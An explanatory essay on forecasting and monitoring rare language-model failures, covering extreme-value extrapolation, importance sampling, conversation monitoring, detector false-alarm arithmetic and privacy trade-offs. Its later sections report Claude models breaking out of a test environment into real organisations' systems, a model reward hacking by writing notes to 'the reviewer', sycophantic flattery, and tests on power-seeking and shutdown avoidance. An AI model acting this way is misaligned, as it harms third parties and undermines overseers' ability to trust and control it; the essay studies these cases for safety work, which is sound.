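A test with no failures is still useful, because some of its prompts come closer to causing a failure than others. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues used these differences to forecast risks in simulated deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous information were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method relies on the test prompts resembling those users later send, and it can fail badly when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test.

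### Measuring how close a prompt comes to failure

The forecast starts with the elicitation probability of each test prompt, which is the chance that the model answers it badly. Sampling 100 answers to a prompt and counting the bad ones cannot measure a probability far below 1%, so most prompts would score zero.

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by choosing one bad answer in advance and calculating the probability that the model would write exactly that text. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so ten tokens at 10% each give one in ten billion. The calculation needs only one pass through the model, and it works even if the answer would never turn up in a sample. However, it ignores every other wording of the same information. They also measured the probability of one key word given the words before it. This gives higher probabilities,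 but assumes that a user can make the model start its answer with those words.

Importance sampling can cover all the wordings without needing millions of samples. The tester samples from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then gives each bad answer a weight to correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = (1 ÷ number of samples) × sum over bad answers of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model)

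Suppose that 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are bad, and that each is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The original model's estimated rate of bad answers is then 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling directly from the original model would take about 10,000 answers to produce one bad answer.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of harmful answers using models altered by changing activations in a direction connected with refusal. On 313 harmful requests, the method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. Many of these requests had a small but real chance of drawing a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 random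 samples. The researchers checked their estimates against samples of that size. This check is weak for the rarest cases, because an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear only about once.

Importance sampling can also give a falsely low estimate if the altered model rarely produces some kind of bad answer that the original would produce. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to prevent this by training the altered model to make the event more likely while limiting how far it moved from the original. They tested the method at probabilities as low as one in a billion, on events whose true rates they could establish separately, such as whether certain tokens appear in a text. With 128 samples from the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true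 rate, on average. But the method requires training an altered model for each event, and the largest model they tried had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

### From the highest scores to a forecast

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

- the worst prompt's risk, which is the largest of these probabilities
- the share of prompts above a threshold, such as those that cause a failure more than half the time
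- the chance of any occurrence if each prompt gets one answer, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few risky prompts can determine all three. If one prompt has a 1% chance of causing a failure and 10,000 others each have a one in 100 million chance, the one prompt accounts for 99% of the expected failures. The method therefore uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

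It first converts each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm. The score has no upper or lower limit, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. A straight line drawn through the probabilities themselves would eventually give a probability above 1, which is impossible.

The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable distribution after rescaling, that distribution must belong to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel family, for which the chance that the maximum exceeds x is:

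1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

The constants μ and β set the location and spread. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε for any tiny ε. So the chance is roughly e^(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in x. The share of individual prompts that score above x is smaller by a nearly constant factor, which shifts the line but leaves its slope unchanged. If S(x) is that share, then for high scores:

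log S(x) ≈ ax + b, where a is negative

The tester fits this line to the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score counts as exceeded by about one prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest by about one in 100. To forecast the score that one prompt in n will exceed, the tester sets S(x) to 1/n and solves for x:

x = −(log n + b) ÷ a

Every tenfold increase in n therefore raises the forecast score by the same amount. Jones and colleagues compare this kind of forecasting to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

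The theory does not guarantee that the Gumbel family is the right one. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with model training, where the logarithm of a model's error tends to fall steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. They suggest that trying more prompts is similar to training for longer. The analogy makes a straight line plausible, but only a comparison with larger samples can confirm it.

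### An illustrative extrapolation

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth-highest is one in a million. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The highest score then rises by about 0.41 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Share of prompts at least this risky | Score | Elicitation probability |
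|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The forecast elicitation probability for the worst prompt among 100,000 is 1.7%, which is 167 times the highest probability in the test. The same line implies that about one prompt in 2.6 million has a probability above 10%.

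The chance of seeing at least one failure is harder to calculate because it combines the risks of all the prompts. If the line holds throughout, that chance is about 12% for 100,000 prompts with one answer each. This is seven times the risk of the worst prompt alone, because many slightly less risky prompts add to it. About 90% of the expected failures come from the riskiest 0.1% of prompts, and a test of about 1,000 prompts would include only about one of those.

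### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each question, meant to draw out the answer without mentioning it. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. When forecasting the chance that the answer would appear at least once, they also reused prompts to simulate deployments of up to 500,000.

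The baseline method fitted a bell curve to all the test scores and used it to estimate the extremes, so its estimates depended mainly on typical prompts. The errors below are averages in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Line through the top ten scores | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt's risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
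| Chance of any occurrence (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line beat the baseline on every measure, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large usually meant a difference of less than two percentage points. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the baseline's by only 0.08.

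The line underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, and underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the line tends to be too high. The method treats the top score among 1,000 as a one-in-1,000 result, but on a log scale the top score is, on average, rarer than that. As a result, scores seem to rise faster than they really do as prompts get rarer.

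These results all concern one fixed wording or one key word. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched for a key word anywhere in the text. The average forecasting error for the worst prompt fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Part of that improvement probably comes from the narrower range of probabilities that 100 answers per prompt can measure, 1% to 100%, which leaves little room for a large error. Assuming that the deployment's worst prompt would be no worse than the test's gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, about a factor of three.

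The researchers also wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, while the baseline was off by 12. The gap was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. There, the forecasts were off by 14 points and the baseline by 18. When the researchers combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods were about equally accurate.

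### Estimating rare outputs from a model's internals

Earlier research estimated the probability of a rare output without extrapolating from risky prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often a random input makes a model rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers, and the chosen tokens ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates by running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

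Some of the methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then used importance sampling to correct for the search. Another worked even if the token never appeared in testing. It recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs, split each recording into two uncorrelated parts, and combined each first part with every second part. This turns n recordings into n² artificial ones, so 65,000 recordings yield more than four billion. The estimate is the share of these artificial activations that would produce the token.

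Searching for triggering inputs gave more accurate estimates than using activations, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in using activations, because a search fails whenever the triggering input is too hard to find. A weakness of their recombination method is that two parts of an activation can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* tested the same models again in 2026, using a method that works towards the rare output in stages. If each of six stages keeps the tenth of activations closest to producing the token, the final group represents one in a million. Recombination's estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens, and the new estimates were centred closer to the true probabilities. But recombination scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates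 heavily. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have.

These methods are far from ready for a commercial chatbot. Their inputs are random strings of tokens instead of real questions, and a single token is rarely enough to distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one. The methods could eventually supply better elicitation probabilities for a forecast, but the tester would still need another way to predict which prompts users will send.

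### What happens when a dialect is missing?

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of prompt is as likely to appear in testing as in deployment. Even when this is true, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt by chance.

The invented chatbot fails on 12% of prompts in a dialect used in one prompt in 2,000, so a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 61% chance of containing none in that dialect. If the chatbot's other prompts follow the line in the example above, the forecast from such a test would be that one prompt in 2.6 million has a risk above 10%, when the real share is one in 2,000. It would also predict a 12% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 prompts, when the dialect alone should cause about six. The tester could not detect the problem from the ten highest scores, because they all come from other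 kinds of prompt.

Including one dialect prompt would not fix the forecast either. That prompt's score would be far above the other nine, and the fitted line would put the worst prompt among 100,000 at about 96%, when the true figure is 12%. The forecast for the same model and users could therefore be 1.7% or 96%, depending on whether the sample happened to include one prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum found a similar problem with real conversations. They took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest risks among 2,050 others by a factor of about 63. They had split the prompts at random, so a change in users cannot explain the error.

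A forecast may be wrong because the small test lacked a kind of prompt, or because the true relationship is curved. If scores rise faster than a straight line as prompts get rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they rise more slowly, it is too high. With only ten points from a small test, it is hard to tell a curve from chance variation. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how a small test can mislead. In a test of 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to make its most toxic answers much more extreme, and a standard check found nothing wrong with the fitted curve. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to about a thirtieth of its size and was no longer meaningful. After a change of scale, the extreme scores of all four models in the study were close to the Gumbel family. This mildly supports the assumption behind the forecasts, though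 Zhou measured the toxicity of answers, not the elicitation probabilities of prompts.

Predictions about repeated attempts have a similar weakness. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual ways of fitting a curve to a few attempts have statistical flaws that make predictions about very many attempts less accurate, especially when data are scarce. A beta-binomial model, which allows the chance of success to vary from one problem to another, predicted more accurately.

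### When the model or its users change

A forecast also applies only to the model and settings that produced its scores. An update or a change to the system prompt may change every elicitation probability, so the tester has to measure them again. Scores calculated from a model's token probabilities leave out the software around the model, so they could not have predicted Whisper's Welsh transcripts.

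A change in users can matter just as much. If the invented chatbot became popular where people speak the dialect, and the dialect's share of prompts rose from one in 2,000 to one in 50, failures would become 40 times as common without any change to the model. Recent traffic is therefore the best source of test prompts, and Sheahan and Carroll got less accurate estimates when they used older public conversations instead. But even recent traffic cannot represent people who have not yet started using the product. Attackers are even harder to represent because they change their prompts when the old ones fail.

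Small changes in wording can also greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. A test that includes each request in only one form could miss nearly all of this risk. The team predicted the worst risk among unseen prompts well, but the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test and contained paraphrases of the same 309 requests.

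Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error. To keep the model from becoming more predictable by becoming more dangerous, they allowed only changes that lowered a prompt's risk. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of about 60. This could help with rare prompts that the developer has already collected, but probably not with a dialect that is also missing from the training prompts.

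Jones and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They did not study changes in the kinds of prompts, they gave no margin of error for their forecasts, and their results could vary with the test set. They suggest checking whether another family of extreme-value distributions fits better and whether the test is large enough to show the extremes. Their simulated deployments were also small enough that a developer could have tested every prompt directly. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with "only slightly more extrapolation" on the graph. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the line would have to stay straight for about twice as many orders of magnitude as anyone has checked.

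## What does monitoring of real conversations find, and what does it miss?

Monitoring starts with the prompts people have already sent, so unlike a forecast, it doesn't depend on a guess about which prompts they will send. But nearly all of these conversations go well, and no team of people could read a billion prompts a day to find the few that went wrong.

### Looking for users who become unhappy

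Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI searches for failures without naming them in advance. The method assumes that people react when a model lets them down, even if they don't realise what went wrong. It has three steps:

1. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, reads past ChatGPT conversations and picks out those in which the user's mood got worse.
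2. The model considers whether ChatGPT did anything that could have caused the change. If so, it writes a diagnosis, quotes its evidence and scores the severity from 0 to 7.
3. Models group similar diagnoses and summarise them, so that staff can see patterns across millions of conversations.

In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and wrote the macro without checking or suggesting a backup. The user then reported that it had deleted all their data. A grader that saw only the request and the code might have passed the answer, because the mistake became obvious only from the user's reply. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. One such message is harmless, so a test of single answers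 would probably have missed the problem.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Worsening mood is therefore a useful clue, but reviewing only those conversations could miss most violations. For example, if mood worsened in 5% of conversations and these had violations at twice the rate of the rest, they would contain only about a tenth of all violations.

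Some failures don't upset the user. ChatGPT once polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. OpenAI's system detected this only because the message itself expressed distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs of this got more thumbs-up than average. A search for unhappy users would probably miss many of these conversations, just as it might have missed people who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery.

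The model that makes the diagnosis, called the judge, also needs the right evidence. When Whisper turned English speech into Welsh, the written record would have contained a Welsh question and a Welsh answer. A judge without the audio might have detected the user's annoyance but not the mistake that caused it.

OpenAI compared three models as judges on a collection of real and red-team conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 beat o3, and o3 beat o1, at estimating severity and finding real problems without raising false alarms. Sheahan concludes that even o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this work. The method also reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5 having a cooler tone and making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the method can detect broad shifts, but weaker evidence about rare faults, partly because the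 labelled collection contained a higher share of problems than real traffic does.

### Why most alarms about a rare fault are false

Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, and a detector flags 99% of the conversations with the fault (its recall) and 0.1% of those without it. In 10 million conversations, the detector would flag 99 of the 100 with the fault and about 10,000 without it, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

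In general, if r is the true failure rate, s the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

share of flags that are correct = s × r ÷ (s × r + f × (1 − r))

Catching every fault would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, but cutting the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would make about half of them correct. A test with many examples of a fault can therefore be misleading. By the same formula, if half the test conversations contained the fault, 99.9% of the original detector's flags would be correct.

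A second stage helps because it has far less to read. In this example, a stronger model checks everything the detector flagged, and a person checks what remains. Each check keeps 95% of the real failures that reach it and 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Conversations checked | Real failures kept | False alarms kept | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast detector | 10,000,000 | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
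| Stronger model | about 10,100 | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Person | about 194 | 89 | 1 | 99% |

Even if the stronger model cost 100 times as much per conversation as the detector, it would add only about a tenth to the bill. But the later stages can't recover what the first one discards. Sharma and colleagues used a cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to screen conversations before Claude Opus 4.5 graded them. The screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so the remaining tenth or so never reached Opus.

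The table also assumes that the stages make unrelated mistakes, but a second model may wrongly flag the same unfamiliar dialect as the detector. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and someone who has seen 99 false alarms may easily dismiss the hundredth flag even when it is correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks but that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives, which left the tasks in use for longer.

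False alarms can distort a measured rate too. Sharma and colleagues graded 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and rated 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. If the grader had wrongly given that rating to just 0.04% of conversations, more than half of the reported cases would be errors. When the researchers compared the grader with people, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs. But the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct rating except "severe". This check therefore can't rule out that the grader wrongly rated 0.04% of conversations as severe.

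### Sampling every language equally

An average over all traffic mostly reflects the most widely used languages. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead sampled equally from each combination of three Claude models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. This gave about 5,000 conversations per combination and 309,815 in total. All involved subjective requests, such as how to handle a conflict with a friend.

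A model labelled each answer with the values it expressed, from a list of 339 that included encouragement and accuracy. The researchers then combined values that tended to appear together into four scales, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. They adjusted the results for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Claude's answers leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian.

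A random sample of the same size could easily have missed such a difference in a less common language. If a language made up 0.2% of traffic and answers in it were warmer than average by a tenth of a standard deviation, the overall average would shift by only 0.0002 standard deviations. A random sample would include about 200 conversations in that language for each model, and the difference would be 1.4 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance error in an average. With 5,000 conversations in that language, it would be about seven times the standard error.

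Users are unlikely to report this kind of difference because they see only their own answers. In an example from Anthropic, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

It is unclear whether the difference is a fault. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or its training may have worked less well in languages with less data. The four scales also account for only about 15% of the variation left after the adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, did the labelling. Anthropic tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

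The study treated Arabic as a single language, so other dialects could have hidden a problem in Iraqi Arabic. The sample was also too small to reliably catch very rare faults. A fault in one of every 1,000 Hindi conversations would appear about 15 times among the roughly 15,500 in the study, and a grader looking for it could find it, but a fault in one of every 100,000 would probably not appear.

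### A search through 481 million transcripts

A company can also monitor the records of its own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

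An outside partner had built the test environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models were also at fault because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been willing to risk real harm to complete a task. The incidents happened outside the released products but affected real organisations.

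For the first review, Anthropic relied on AI agents to search the records quickly, and they missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Even a perfect detector would have missed this incident unless someone had run it on those transcripts.

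Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage selected the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that contained simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents (seven runs in total) and no others of similar or greater severity.

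Because real cases were so rare, even a very accurate reviewer could have produced mostly false alarms. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, staff would have had to check about 920 false alarms alongside the seven real runs. The search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring because a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. But Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it designed the search, and an unknown one could have been harder to detect.

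Nobody outside Anthropic had reported the intrusions. When the company published its first report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including any of the seven runs.

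Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted scope. The company has since added such tests but expects other gaps remain. It considers designing tests that represent how a model will behave in real use an open research problem.

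The incidents happened during tests that Anthropic regularly runs before release, so its records already contained the evidence. The January transcript went unnoticed for about seven months. Reading more of the records could have revealed behaviour that the test designers had not anticipated. Anthropic now has a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also extended automated review to most other internal use of its agents.

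### Why small groups may go unheard

User complaints can reveal faults that internal checks miss, as they did with ChatGPT's Welsh replies and its first overuse of "goblin". Anthropic says users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples enabled it to identify and fix the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ (2026). Few people can produce evidence like that, and someone who gets a reply in the wrong language on their phone may have only a screenshot.

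Complaints from a small group can also go unnoticed among everyone else's. The invented chatbot has 100 million users, and the 50,000 who write in the dialect receive 60,000 bad answers a day. If one bad answer in 1,000 leads to a complaint, the company receives 60 complaints a day about them. If one user in 10,000 also complains about something else each day, it receives another 10,000. That number would typically vary by about 100 from day to day by chance alone, so nobody would notice the extra 60.

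The same 60 complaints would be obvious if the company could sort all its complaints by dialect, because the number from speakers of that dialect would rise from about five a day to 65. But complaint forms don't usually record how someone speaks or writes. A model could instead group the complaints by what they describe, as OpenAI's method does with its diagnoses.

Real complaints would probably be even fewer, because people don't always blame the software. A person writing in a second language may blame their English for a poor answer, and someone with a strong accent may simply repeat the question. This is a reasonable guess rather than a measured effect. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that people who act on Claude's advice and regret it may never return to the conversation to say so. This is one reason the researchers regard their counts of actual harm as a lower limit.

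Failures also disappear from the monitoring data when the users who experience them leave. If a tenth of the remaining dialect speakers stopped using the chatbot each week and nobody replaced them, only about 35% would be left after ten weeks. The number of failures would have fallen by about 65% even though nothing had been fixed, and a company that tracked only the total might conclude that the problem was going away.

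Anthropic began to investigate the faults of August 2025 only after weeks of growing complaints, even though those faults affected many users. A fault that affects a small group at a steady rate may never cause complaints to grow.

### Gradual release and rollback

A gradual release limits the harm from a new fault but also produces less evidence of it. If the company first gives a faulty update to a random 1% of its users, about 500 dialect speakers will receive it and get 600 bad answers a day instead of 60,000. At one complaint per 1,000 bad answers, they will send about four complaints in a week. The company could easily expand the release before anyone noticed a pattern.

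Automated grading would provide more evidence. A grader that checked every answer in that 1% would have 600 failures a day to find, but it would also produce false alarms among the 10 million answers. The company could also include more people from small groups in the first stage, as in a stratified test. This would expose these groups to more of the risk, so it would be fair only if the company watched their results closely and could withdraw the update quickly.

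Rolling back to an earlier version can stop the harm before engineers understand the cause, but only if that version lacks the fault. It would not help if every version of a speech recogniser had learned to mistake some English for Welsh.

Developers can also roll back a model during training. Anthropic says it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026 because the model had begun to show signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic changed the training tasks and returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned the habit. Monitoring caught this fault in the model before release.

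### How much privacy should monitoring cost?

A company can find more faults by storing and reading more conversations, but those conversations include private details about people's health, relationships and work. OpenAI's reruns of past conversations and its search for worsening moods include only people who let the company use their data, so both underrepresent any group that often refuses.

Anthropic developed a tool called Clio to study conversations without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. The published results also exclude business customers.

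These protections can hide the people a search for rare failures needs to find. Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a 100-person village or a 15-person business, so a village's dialect might not appear in the results. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of what Clio would remove. A fault in one of every 100,000 conversations would appear only about ten times in a sample of a million, so Clio would remove a group made up of those conversations.

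A sample of five million would contain about 50 cases. Analysing it would cost about $2,400 at the rate Tamkin and colleagues reported in 2024, $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. But the cases might still not end up in the same group. People who share a dialect ask about cooking, homework and the law, so software that sorts conversations by topic would scatter the cases. Sorting by what went wrong would work better. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns.

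When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it relaxes some of these protections by keeping small groups and letting a few authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. It has used Clio to look for harmless conversations that its safety classifiers had wrongly flagged. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers looked for groups with low ratings but many flags. They found requests for help with CVs and discussions of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A similar comparison might have exposed the blocked questions about Iraqi words, if enough people had asked them.

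Business customers often object to any storage of their data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping it for 30 days, because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company announced after complaints, especially from regulated industries. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems search for serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a system that checks for safety problems without keeping prompts or answers.

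Both systems are meant to catch dangerous use, not odd or unhelpful answers. If companies monitored quality in the same way, with each customer seeing only its own warnings, a rare fault could remain hidden. Suppose that 1,000 businesses each have 10,000 conversations and that one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong. There would be about 100 failures, but if they occurred at random, around 905 businesses would see none and 90 would see exactly one. Someone would have to combine the businesses' counts to notice a pattern, which might be possible without sharing the conversations.

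Deleting records also prevents a company from checking them for a fault it learns about later. Anthropic found the January incident in August because it had kept the transcript of its own test. If the same evidence had been in a customer's conversation with a 30-day retention limit, it would have been deleted about six months before anyone knew to look for it.
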